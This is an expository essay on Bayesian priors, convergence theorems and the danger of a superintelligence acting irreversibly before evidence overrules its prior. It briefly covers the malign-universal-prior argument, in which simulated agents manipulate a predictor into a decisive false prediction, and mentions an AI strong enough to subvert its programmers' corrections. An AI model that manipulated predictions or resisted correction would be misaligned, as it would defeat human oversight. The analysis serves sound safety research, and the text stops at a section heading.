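# High-stakes choices a superintelligence makes before its beliefs converge

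## What does it mean for a superintelligence to act before its beliefs converge?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Like any reasoner, such a system treats some answers to a question as likelier than others before it looks at the evidence. These initial assumptions usually matter less as evidence accumulates. Two investigators who disagree at the outset tend to reach similar conclusions once they have studied enough of the same data, and statisticians then say that their initial assumptions have "washed out". But if a superintelligence takes a large, irreversible step while it still has little evidence, the step reflects whatever assumptions it started with, and it can't undo the step even if it later learns that those assumptions were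 wrong.

### Beliefs, evidence and choice

The usual theory of such learning is Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree and writes each degree as a probability between 0 and 1. The prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to competing hypotheses before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Bostrom represents probability as sand spread evenly over a sheet of paper, which is divided into areas, one for each way the world could be. When an observation rules out some of the areas, the reasoner sweeps the sand off them and spreads it evenly over the rest, so the total amount of sand never changes. In his version, simpler worlds have larger areas and so more sand, and a world is simple if a short computer program can describe it completely.

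Most evidence does not rule a hypothesis out. It only fits one hypothesis better than another, and Bayes' rule says how far the probabilities should then move:

posterior probability of H, given E = (probability of E if H is true × prior probability of H) ÷ overall probability of E

Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, applies the rule to a coin that lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Suppose a reasoner starts out 90% confident that it has the 40% coin and 10% confident that it has the 60% coin, and the first toss comes up heads. The overall probability of heads was (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42. The posterior for the 60% coin is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.42, or about 14%, which is a move in the right direction but only by about four percentage points.

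An agent also needs a rule for turning beliefs into actions. The prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), is expected utility theory. Under this theory, the agent gives each possible outcome of an act a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. Philosophers have challenged the theory over infinite values, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. It is still the natural place to start because it shows exactly where the prior enters a decision.

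Suppose someone offers the reasoner a single binding bet on the coin. Accepting gains 1 unit if the coin favours tails and loses 3 if it favours heads; declining gains nothing. Accepting is better whenever the probability that the coin favours heads is below 25%. Here is how three agents with different priors would respond to a run of heads.

| Prior for the heads-favouring coin | After 1 head | After 3 heads in a row | After 20 heads in a row |
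|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 14% | 27% | 99.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the coin actually favours heads and the offer closes after the first toss. The agent that began at 50% declines. The agent that began at 10% accepts, expecting to gain about 0.43, and loses 3. All three agents saw the same toss, wanted the same things and followed the same rules.

The agent with a prior of zero also accepts, and it would keep accepting forever, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a number and any multiple of zero is zero. Some Bayesians therefore defend a norm called Regularity, which requires a reasoner to give every logically consistent proposition a probability above zero. The norm has critics, and Lin's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who violates it without seeming incoherent. The agent spreads belief evenly over every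 possible bias a coin might have, and so gives probability zero to the coin's being exactly fair. This does little harm, since the agent can still become confident that the bias is very close to one half. A prior of zero is harmful when it rules out a whole region of possibilities that contains the truth.

The agent that began at 10% lost for a different reason. Its prior was reasonable, it was open to persuasion, and it updated correctly. Two more heads would have taken it past 25% and led it to decline the bet. Its beliefs were converging, but the bet closed before it had seen enough evidence. This is what it means to act before one's beliefs converge, where "convergence" is the tendency of posteriors to approach the truth, or one another, as evidence accumulates.

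When there is a deadline, the difference between the two failures becomes a matter of degree. An agent that gave the heads-favouring coin a prior of one in a million would need to see 32 heads in a row before it declined the bet. That is no obstacle for an agent that can toss coins all afternoon, but an agent that sees only three tosses would make the same choice if its prior were zero.

### The hope of benign convergence

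Bostrom takes up the choice of a prior late in his book, in a list of four components that anyone building a superintelligence ought to be able to explain and justify. "Goal content" is what the system should pursue. "Decision theory" is the rule by which it turns goals and beliefs into choices, and the candidates differ, for instance, in whether they leave the system open to extortion. "Epistemology" covers the prior, along with any other assumptions about the world. "Ratification" concerns whether people review the system's plans before it carries them out. (He allows in a note that the first three may not come apart neatly in a real system.)

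Bostrom thinks the dangerous case is an epistemology good enough to make a system effective in most situations but flawed on one matter of crucial importance. He compares such a system to a quick-witted person whose whole outlook rests on a false dogma. In his view, the argument that epistemology is the least worrying of the four overlooks this case. That argument rests on a point he grants, that a system with badly broken standards of evidence would not be very intelligent and so could not do much damage. An AI might give zero probability to the universe being infinite, and then no amount of astronomical evidence would change its belief. It might give zero probability to the universe being uncomputable, as many of the priors in the technical literature do. It might also rule out in advance that minds are distinct from bodies, or that there are irreducible moral facts. None of these assumptions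 would necessarily prevent it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.

This could happen even if the designers were not dogmatic, because leaving a possibility out has the same effect as deliberately assigning it zero probability. Bostrom points out that if nineteenth-century scientists had been asked to define the set of all possible worlds in terms of their physics, they would probably have left out curved spacetime and the many-worlds form of quantum theory.

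He adds a rather different case from anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer. One disputed principle in anthropics holds that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Two systems that disagree about this principle can interpret the same data differently, and more data need not lead them to agree, because they disagree about how the data should count.

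Bostrom expects "benign convergence" when priors stop short of such extremes. Any of a wide class of epistemologies would eventually lead to similar beliefs, because enough evidence and analysis "would tend to wash out any moderate differences in prior expectations". Designers therefore only need to avoid a prior so extreme that the system could not learn vital truths even from extensive experience.

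He supports this claim with a note citing a textbook on Bayesian reasoning and two papers on when Bayesian agents can rationally disagree once each knows the other's opinion. The best known of these results, which Robert Aumann proved in 1976, assumes that the agents share a prior, so it cannot show that different priors converge. He also doesn't indicate in the note how much evidence convergence takes. In a second note, he suggests that "a mixture model", which combines a wide range of priors, might be good enough. This is a sensible protection against giving a true hypothesis zero probability, because a hypothesis keeps some probability in the mixture as long as one of the priors gives it some. It does less to shorten the time before beliefs converge. If only one of a thousand equally weighted priors gives the true hypothesis any appreciable probability, the mixture starts out giving it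 less than a thousandth.

According to *Essays on Learning and Induction*, two Bayesian agents will each be certain that their posteriors will merge as shared information accumulates, provided their priors do not assign probability zero to different events. This condition deals with dogmatism, but it does not set a date for the merging. Lin's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that critics have long complained that "the long run might be too long", and that a guarantee about the long run does not constrain what a reasoner believes in the short run. One reply is that eventual self-correction is only a minimum qualification for a prior, and that further requirements can be added. That seems right, but it concedes that the minimum does not protect an early decision.

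Bostrom's claim depends on what counts as a "moderate" difference between priors, which in turn depends on how much evidence arrives before the choice. A prior of 10% for the heads-favouring coin is moderate for an agent that will see twenty tosses, but ruinous for one that will see only one.

### The missing deadline

This gap is curious because Bostrom sees the problem of timing quite clearly when he discusses decision theory. Since people may not know which decision theory is correct, he considers letting the AI work out which one they would have chosen after long thought. But the AI would have to act on some interim theory in the meantime, and it might make "irreversibly bad decisions", such as rewriting itself to run on a flawed theory from then on. He suggests giving the AI a deliberately simplified form of rationality for this period. He returns to the problem of timing with an example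 about blackmail. An agent known to refuse blackmail deters people from trying it, so an agent that can be blackmailed has good reason to become one that refuses, but it has to realize this before a credible threat arrives.

A similar argument applies to beliefs. Before an AI reaches a well-supported posterior, it also has to act on an interim posterior that still depends heavily on its prior. Bostrom comes close to saying this when he remarks that letting an AI work out its own epistemology would raise many of the same issues as letting it work out its own decision theory. He then turns to benign convergence, and his remaining warning about priors concerns extreme ones.

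A bad decision theory is more likely to stay wrong than a merely inaccurate prior, because evidence corrects the prior automatically, while an AI with a bad enough decision theory may see no reason to replace it. But even an error that gets corrected may be corrected too late. The agent in the blackmail example sees its mistake only after the damage is done. Bostrom writes that an imperfect superintelligence with sound fundamentals would gradually repair itself, and from then on do as much good "as if it had been perfect from the outset". That holds only if nothing irreplaceable is lost during the repairs.

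### Little data, little time, no way back

An inaccurate prior does lasting harm only in certain circumstances, which probably do not arise in most of what a superintelligence would do. For example, a system that misjudges the strength of a new alloy can test a sample and try again.

One circumstance is a shortage of relevant data. An observation changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. A coin toss whose result was equally likely under both hypotheses would have left every figure in the table unchanged. A superintelligence might have read everything ever written and still have almost no evidence about whether some unprecedented kind of accident is possible.

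A superintelligence can run out of time even where the data exist or would be easy to collect, because it has to both receive the evidence and work out what it implies before it chooses. Bostrom speaks of evidence "and analysis", and no physical machine could do the analysis in full. He considers only the possible worlds that consist of one computer monitor with a million pixels, each on or off. There are 2 to the power of a million such worlds, which is more than all the computations he expects ever to take place in the observable universe. A real system has to take shortcuts, and its analysis still takes time.

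The third circumstance is that the choice is irreversible, which puts some outcomes out of reach whatever the agent learns later. If the agent could have withdrawn from the coin bet after three tosses, its 10% prior would have done little or no harm. The harm lasts only if the choice is irreversible, and a shortage of either data or time is then enough for the prior to determine what the agent chooses. Even then, the prior makes a difference only when changing it would change the choice. Agents that began at 10% and at 5% would have accepted the same bet.

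People can sometimes recover from a system's mistakes by noticing that it has gone wrong and correcting it. Bostrom is thinking of this kind of correction the one time he sets a deadline for an AI's beliefs. In a note on how an AI might learn human values, he asks how to give it "sufficiently sensible initial beliefs", at least by the time it is strong enough to subvert its programmers' attempts to correct it. That is a good deadline, but an earlier one may be needed, because a system still fully under its programmers' control could do something irreversible on their instructions, acting on beliefs that neither it nor they had yet had the chance to check.

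## What do the convergence theorems promise, and when?

A family of theorems that mathematicians proved between 1949 and 1982 supports Bostrom's expectation that evidence will wash out moderate differences between priors. Some of the theorems cover very wide classes of priors, but nearly all their guarantees concern the limit of infinite data.

### Certainty about one's own success

The oldest of them is Joseph Doob's, from 1949. It concerns an agent watching independent repetitions of one process, such as tosses of the same coin. Write θ for the unknown quantity that governs the process (here, the chance of heads) and Π for the agent's prior over the possible values of θ. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, makes two further assumptions. One is a technical condition that lets the agent average over θ. The other is that any two values of θ give different probabilities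 to at least one observable event, since otherwise no data could tell them apart. Then there is a set Θ₁ of values, with Π(Θ₁) = 1, such that whenever the true value lies in Θ₁ and B is any neighbourhood of it,

Π(B | first n observations) → 1 as n → ∞, with probability 1

Under its own prior, the agent is certain that it will eventually become arbitrarily confident of something arbitrarily close to the truth.

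The proof relies on the fact that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule expects tomorrow's probability for a hypothesis to equal today's, on average. If it expected a rise, it would already have raised the probability. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges to a limit with probability 1. The limit must be the truth, because the frequencies of the outcomes in an infinite run identify θ.

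The condition Π(Θ₁) = 1 is a weak guarantee, because it means only that the values at which learning fails have probability zero under the agent's own prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme case of an agent whose prior puts all its probability on θ = 0. The theorem holds even for this agent, because its prior gives probability zero to every value at which learning fails. Miller thinks this criticism misses the point, since a well-chosen prior makes the exceptions very few. If θ is a finite list of numbers and the prior has positive density everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume. But he concedes that nobody can tell from the theorem whether a particular value is an exception.

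Convergence is harder to guarantee when the unknown is more complicated than a few numbers. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) sets out results that the statistician David Freedman published in 1963 and 1965. If a process has finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the truth exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. If it has infinitely many, meeting that condition does not guarantee convergence. Freedman showed that, for any two hypotheses about the chances of the outcomes, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but makes the agent ever more confident in the second when the first is true. Priors that lead to the truth whichever hypothesis is true do exist for such problems, but designers have to seek them out, because spreading probability widely does not guarantee convergence.

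### When two agents come to agree

The classic theorem on the merging of two agents' posteriors is David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's, from 1962. Let the agents have probabilities P and Q over endless streams of observations, and suppose that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives zero (mathematicians say that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P). Write ω^t for the first t observations, which both agents have seen. Then

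largest value, over all events E, of |P(E | ω^t) − Q(E | ω^t)| → 0, with Q-probability 1

The events E include ones about the whole infinite future, and the agreement holds for all of them at once. If Q gives the true probabilities, an agent that has not ruled out anything that might really happen will eventually predict as well as if it knew those probabilities.

According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), absolute continuity is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. It requires more than agreement about which finite sequences of observations are possible. For example, one agent may be sure that a coin lands heads 40% of the time, and another may be sure that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both give positive probability to every finite run of tosses, so neither will ever see anything it thought impossible. But the first is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 40%,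 and the second gives that event probability zero, so absolute continuity fails and they disagree forever.

The two agents also have to see the same data. If they act differently, they will usually observe different things, and the theorem no longer applies. A separate theory is needed for agents whose actions determine what they observe.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir extended these results in 1982 to hypotheses stated in a formal language that includes arithmetic, such as "every raven is black" or statements with several layers of "for every" and "there is". Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be a list of observable statements rich enough that any two possible worlds differ on at least one of them. An agent in world w learns, one after another, whether each is true. For every sentence ψ in the language,

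Pr(ψ | what the agent in w has learned from φ₁ to φₙ) → 1 if ψ is true in w, and → 0 if it is false

for all worlds outside a set of prior probability zero. A second part of the theorem gives merging for two agents who assign probability zero to the same sentences.

This is a strong result, because it covers questions that no finite amount of evidence could settle. But it has the same limitation as Doob's theorem, since the probability of the exceptions is again calculated from the prior itself. It also requires countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, points out that this rule is controversial. Bruno de Finetti's counterexample was a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so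 on. Each ticket has probability zero of winning, yet one is certain to win.

### A finite budget of errors

Ray Solomonoff's theorem comes closest to giving a rate. It concerns an agent that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s with a universal prior, M, which mixes the predictions of every computer program and roughly halves a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. Let μ be the true process, which must be computable, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The bound, as Rathmanner and Hutter state it in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), is

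expected sum, over all steps and both possible next bits, of (M's probability − μ's probability)² < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

The value of ln 2 is about 0.693, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ. (Some texts give half of K(μ) ln 2 because they count only the error in the probability of a 1, and not the equal error in the probability of a 0.) For a process with a 1,000-bit description, the expected total is less than about 693 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs. Since infinitely many errors have a finite sum, they must eventually shrink towards zero.

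The convergence theorems limit the total error but not when the errors occur. This is easiest to see when the true sequence involves no chance. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a sharper inequality for that case: the sum of −ln(M's probability for the bit that actually comes next) is at most K ln 2. Each time M gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less, it adds at least ln 2 to the sum. A sequence with a 1,000-bit description therefore allows at most 1,000 such mistakes, but they may come at any point, even after M has predicted a million bits perfectly.

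The size of the budget also depends on an arbitrary choice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes two standard complaints: the length of a program depends on the programming language (strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine), and no computer can calculate M. If μ takes 1,000 more bits to describe in one language than in another, the budget for the first language allows up to 1,000 more mistakes. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) concludes that there is no universal prior and generalizes an argument of Hilary Putnam's. In its simplest form, the argument is that for any predictor a machine could run, a program can compute which bit the predictor gives the higher probability at each step and output the other one. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong.

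### No deadline that covers every prior

Each of these theorems implies that, for any suitable prior and truth, the agent's beliefs eventually become good and stay good. But there is no single time by which every suitable prior has produced good beliefs, and the proof of this takes only a few lines.

Let T be the true hypothesis and F a false one, and fix any number n of observations, however large. Suppose that each observation has finitely many possible outcomes and that F gives every possible run of n outcomes some probability. There are finitely many such runs, so one of them favours T over F the most. Call the likelihood ratio for that run R. Now give T a prior ε above zero, but so small that ε ÷ (1 − ε) is at most 1 ÷ 99R, and give F the rest. By Bayes' rule, whatever the agent observes,

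posterior odds of T against F = ε ÷ (1 − ε) × likelihood ratio ≤ (1 ÷ 99R) × R = 1 ÷ 99

So after n observations the agent is still at least 99% confident of the false hypothesis. It has not ruled out either hypothesis, and its beliefs will eventually converge on the truth if further observations keep distinguishing T from F.

For the coins that land heads 40% or 60% of the time, the run most favourable to the 60% coin is all heads, and R is 1.5 to the power n. If n is 1,000, the required prior for the 60% coin is about 1 in 10 to the power 178. If the 60% coin is the one being tossed, an agent that starts with this prior will still favour the 40% coin after any 1,000 tosses, and will typically need about 5,000 to reach even odds.

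Priors this extreme are routine under the universal prior, where a hypothesis starts at about those odds if its shortest program is 592 bits longer than its rival's. That is 74 bytes, less than a line of ordinary text. The agent might have good reasons for favouring the shorter program, but it would still be wrong for a long time if the longer one were true.

### Right until the decisive moment

An agent can also be wrong late, even if it never gave the truth a tiny prior, when two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything it has seen so far. Let T be the hypothesis that a sequence is all 0s, and F the hypothesis that it is 0s until step n and then switches to 1. Before step n, both give probability 1 to every observation, so the data don't change the odds between them. If n is more than a billion, an agent that began at nine to one in favour of F is still at nine to one after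 a billion 0s.

At step n the agent gives probability 10% to what actually happens, which uses up −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, of its error budget of 693. One observation then rules out F permanently. If the agent was predicting the weather, it has made one bad forecast, but if it staked everything on step n, it has lost everything even though the bound still holds.

A preference for short programs offers some protection here, since a program that switches normally has to contain the step at which it switches. Specifying an arbitrary step among the first million takes about 20 bits, which cuts the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million. But in 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some programs avoid this penalty, and that the universal prior might give them so much weight that it is "malign".

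Mark Xu sets out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). A short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws. Given enough simulated time, some such universes will contain intelligent beings with aims of their own. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere makes important decisions using a universal prior. They could then control the part of their universe that the program prints as output, making it match that person's observations until the program had gained a lot of weight, and then falsify a prediction that a major decision depended on. The switch to a false prediction follows from the beings' aims, so the program needs no extra code to specify when it happens.

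Xu's estimates suggest that such a roundabout program could compete with a direct one. Xu guesses that the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule), a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life, and a way of reading off the output would together take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The information that picks out one important decision, made with one particular version of the prior, might take a million bytes. Any program that fits the observations has to include that information, so simulating a universe adds relatively little to the program's length. Xu thinks the beings might also multiply their influence by a million to a billion by concentrating on people whose version of the prior gives extra weight to their universe, and by another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions. These numbers are guesses,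 and the argument depends heavily on them.

One objection is that beings inside a program can't see which events in their world the program prints, though Xu suggests that they could broadcast through many simple channels at once. Another is that simulating other universes would take a lot of computing power, and the beings might have better uses for it. A third is that groups with opposite aims might cancel out each other's influence, although for any given prior one especially simple universe might outweigh the rest.

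The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone using a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that must simulate whole galaxies before making a prediction is extremely slow. One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require simulation. An expert advising a government can guess which signals make officials trust an adviser without simulating the government. Another commenter, in the discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), pointed out that limiting both the length and the running time of programs still gives a bound much like Solomonoff's. That makes the uncomputability less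 important, but a limit on running time would also exclude many of the slow universes that the malign prior argument depends on.

Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff's method does not account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Anything that reasons about our universe is part of it, and Wyeth thinks this mistake could leave an opening for manipulation, but still has many reservations about the argument. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi argues that the worry does not depend on the universal prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a version of it for AI systems trained to predict data. Such a system might come to believe that a simulation generated its training data, and predict that whoever runs the simulation is about to intervene.

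So the malign prior remains a conjecture, and nostalgebraist's point about speed is a good reason to doubt that it applies to systems anyone would build. The more modest point about T and F doesn't depend on simulated beings. Suppose an engineer has tested a beam only up to ten tonnes, and two hypotheses give the same predictions up to that load but differ on whether the beam will snap at eleven. The engineer can't use the test results to choose between them and has to judge from earlier knowledge which is more likely.

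### Low stakes and high stakes

A guarantee of finitely many errors is useful when no single error matters much. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. He assumes low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train an AI on. Under this assumption, a system may behave badly for a while in unfamiliar conditions, but its developers can keep retraining it on the new data before anything irreversible happens.

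He also gives a formal version. Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one of them can change the total utility, assuming that the system behaves well from then on, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain it on the latest data. The goal is to lose no more, compared with a system that always does what its developers want, than

a constant × ρ × k × √T

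If ρ, k and the constant are all 1, the system may lose up to 100 over 10,000 decisions, which is 1% of the most it could possibly lose. Over a million decisions it may lose up to 1,000, or 0.1%, so the average loss keeps falling as the system learns. But if one of the 10,000 decisions has 10,000 units at stake, ρ is 10,000 and the permitted loss rises to a million. The formula still holds, but it no longer rules anything out, because a million is about fifty times the total at stake.

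Standard training methods provably satisfy a bound of this kind only for convex problems, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for training neural networks, which is not a convex problem. He also warns that low-stakes settings can still be unsafe, since a society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. He calls the high-stakes half of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says he doesn't quite know how to formulate it.

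Solomonoff's theorem is a low-stakes guarantee because it limits the sum of the errors and gives every step the same weight, whether the agent is choosing a font or launching something it can't call back.

### Are Bayesians too sure of themselves?

The theorems also imply that an agent must be certain of its own eventual success, a feature philosophers have debated. Belot calls this "orgulity", an old word for pride.

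Belot's main example is an agent that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. Every finite beginning is compatible with either answer. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen, some continuation would raise its probability for "periodic" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. An open-minded agent can therefore be made to change its mind forever, by a sequence that alternates between bits that make "periodic" look likely and bits that make it look unlikely. Belot says that such a sequence "flummoxes" the prior.

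Belot uses a topological notion of size, which depends on which sequences lie close to which others and not on anyone's probabilities. By this standard, an agent with an open-minded prior fails on the typical sequence, and the sequences on which it succeeds form a negligible set. Yet the agent must give probability zero to the whole set of sequences on which it will fail. Belot objects that Bayesianism forbids the agent to admit that it might fail. He doesn't object to the failure itself, since every open-minded method fails on this problem, Bayesian or not.

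Banning open-minded priors would not solve the problem. Belot considers Bayesian forecasters who give a probability of snow each day. Each is certain that its forecasts will, in the long run, match how often it snows, both on the days when it called snow likely and on the days when it called snow unlikely. But each forecaster is wrong about this for topologically typical sequences of weather.

Lin lists replies by Simon Huttegger, Brian Weatherson, Adam Elga, and Jessi Cisewski and colleagues. Huttegger argues that the charge is much weaker if we read the theorems as claims about large but finite numbers of observations. Weatherson accepts the argument against agents who assign a single precise probability to everything, and concludes that some beliefs should be represented by a range of probabilities. Elga traces the problem to countable additivity. A Bayesian who rejects that rule can coherently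 doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth.

In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong and colleagues show that an agent with the "modest" beliefs Elga proposes as a way out, or with similar ones from Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, can become certain of a false hypothesis as evidence accumulates. Such an agent may end up worse off than one that merely keeps changing its mind.

The most damaging reply to Belot seems to be from Cisewski and colleagues, who attack his standard of size. In a topologically typical sequence, the running share of 1s swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. An agent that treated "typical" as "likely" would have to expect this of every coin, which is an immodest opinion. Belot has shown that the agent's certainty comes from its prior and that nothing independent supports it, but he hasn't shown that the failures are likely.

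An agent with a deadline can be certain that it will eventually learn the truth and still be unsure whether it has learned it yet, so that certainty is not dangerous in itself. The danger is that the agent has to use the same prior to estimate its present chance of being wrong. Before the first toss, the agent that gives the 60% coin a prior of 1 in 10 to the power 178 also puts its chance of being badly misled after a thousand tosses at about that figure, so it sees no reason to wait.

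### Judging a prior by where it leads

Lin proposes first deciding how posteriors should change as evidence comes in, then working backwards to the priors that would produce those changes. Most Bayesians instead choose a prior first and then ask whether it will converge. Lin traces his approach to work by Freedman, Rudolf Carnap and Abner Shimony in the 1960s and early 1970s, and argues that some requirements on posteriors are as fundamental as the usual requirements on priors.

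Lin's simplest example is the question of whether all ravens are black, assuming that if they aren't, a raven of another colour will eventually turn up. If priors can be infinitesimal, as some philosophers allow, a prior above zero for "yes" may not be enough for an agent to learn the answer. An infinitesimal probability is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, and an agent that gives "yes" such a prior may never reach 50%, however many black ravens it sees. Lin would rule out that prior directly, by requiring that the posterior for the true answer approach 1 whichever answer is true.

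Lin's more striking example is fitting a curve to noisy data without assuming its general shape, which is close to what much of machine learning does. In one series of models, model k divides the horizontal axis into 2 to the power k equal intervals and lets the curve take a different constant value on each. In 1998 Persi Diaconis and Freedman considered priors that obey countable additivity and spread some probability throughout every model. For the posterior to converge to the true curve, whatever it is, the prior probability of model k must fall faster than 1 ÷ k! as k grows (k! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to k). Requiring convergence therefore leads to a steep initial preference for simple models, a form of Ockham's razor. Lin argues that neither of the two traditional approaches can justify this preference. One requires only that a prior be coherent, and the other requires that it also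 be as even as possible.

This is an advance on choosing priors by taste, because it gives a reason to reject priors that would never learn. It helps much less with an early decision. The agent with the absurdly small prior for the 60% coin passes Lin's test, since it eventually converges on the truth. The razor can even hurt an agent that must decide early. One divided by 20! is about 4 in 10^19, so if the truth requires model 20, it may start with a very low prior probability. That model has about a million free values, and any method would need a lot of data to fit it, but an agent that must act before the data arrive will rely on a much simpler model.

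Lin's method could be adapted to a deadline by asking where the posteriors would stand on the day of the decision, given the evidence that could reach the agent by then. This test would be harder to pass, and applying it would require estimating how strong that evidence is likely to be.

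## How much evidence does it take to overrule the prior?

Estimating how strong the evidence will be by the day of a decision requires a unit of evidence, and the simplest one comes from writing Bayes' rule in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Each independent observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

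log of posterior odds = log of prior odds + sum of the logs of the likelihood ratios

The unit of evidence is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 6.9 nats multiply them by about 1,000.

### One act, three priors

Suppose a system can take an act that gains 1 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous, or decline it for a payoff of 0. The act is worth taking only when the odds of disaster are below 1 to 1,000. The system can run small trials first. If the act is safe, no trial ever shows a fault, and if it is dangerous, each trial has a chance of just under 1% of showing one. A clean trial is therefore slightly more probable if the act is safe, so it provides 0.01 nats of evidence that the act is safe.

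| Prior probability of disaster | Reassurance needed | Clean trials needed | Chance of going ahead if the act is in fact dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | none | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 2.3 nats | about 231 | about 10% |
| 50% | 6.9 nats | about 691 | about 0.1% |

The last column is the chance that a dangerous act gets through all the trials without showing a fault. The agent that starts at 0.01% runs no trials, so it would get no warning if the act were dangerous. It expects to gain about 0.9, so acting isn't reckless by its own standards.

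The general formula for the rate of evidence, when hypothesis S is true and its rival is D, is

average evidence per observation = sum, over all possible outcomes, of P(outcome if S) × ln[P(outcome if S) ÷ P(outcome if D)]

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. For the coins that land heads 40% or 60% of the time, it is about 0.081 nats per toss. An agent that gives the true coin a prior of 1 in 10 to the power 178 needs about 410 nats of evidence to overcome that prior, which takes roughly 5,000 tosses on average. Each toss moves the log-odds by 0.41 nats in one direction or the other, so an unlucky agent can wait much longer.

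How fast evidence accumulates also depends on which hypothesis is true. In the trials, a single fault would prove the act dangerous, but evidence of safety builds up slowly.

No reasoner can expect more evidence from an observation than the divergence allows, but a more intelligent one can design better observations. If a trial exposed a dangerous act 63% of the time, each clean result would be worth 1 nat, and seven of them would satisfy even the agent that started at 50%. This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to need less data than people do, provided such a trial exists. If any harm would appear only at full scale, small trials would come out clean whether or not the act is dangerous, so they would provide no evidence.

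### Higher stakes

An agent needs reassurance equal to the logarithm of the loss-to-gain ratio plus the logarithm of its prior odds of disaster. The table gives the number of clean trials needed for larger and smaller losses, with the gain still at 1.

| Loss if the act is dangerous | Prior of 0.01% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 231 | 691 |
| 1 million | 461 | 922 | 1,382 |
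| 1 billion | 1,151 | 1,613 | 2,072 |

The number of trials needed grows slowly with the size of the possible loss. The agent that starts at 50% needs only three times as many trials when the loss is a million times larger. But all three agents then agree to act only after 2,072 trials, up from 691, so the prior can affect the decision for longest when a mistake would do the most harm.

High stakes also give some protection. When the loss is a billion, all three agents decline until they have seen 1,151 clean trials, despite their differences. But an agent that starts with a far lower probability of disaster, such as one in 100 billion, would act without seeing a single trial.

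### When more data doesn't help

Some questions have an evidence rate of zero, meaning that more data doesn't help decide between the possible answers. Economists call these identification problems, and Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, ask whether a superintelligence would be any better at them. One of their examples is election polling in the United States, where recent polls have commonly had response rates below 2%. Suppose exactly 2% of the people contacted respond, and half of them support a candidate. If nothing is known about everyone else, the candidate's true support could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Contacting ten times as many people leaves that range unchanged, because any two hypotheses about the people who don't respond fit the responses equally well.

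The same difficulty affects every comparison of treatments, because nobody can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have done on the other. Dominitz and Manski think it can be resolved only by an assumption or by a different kind of data, such as official records on the people who didn't respond. For a Bayesian, the assumption is a part of the prior that more of the same data will never overrule.

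They see no indication that the current approach to machine learning will outperform people here. That judgement could soon be out of date, but the limit on what the data can show applies to any reasoner. A superintelligence could do better only by finding the other kind of data.

### Simple in which language?

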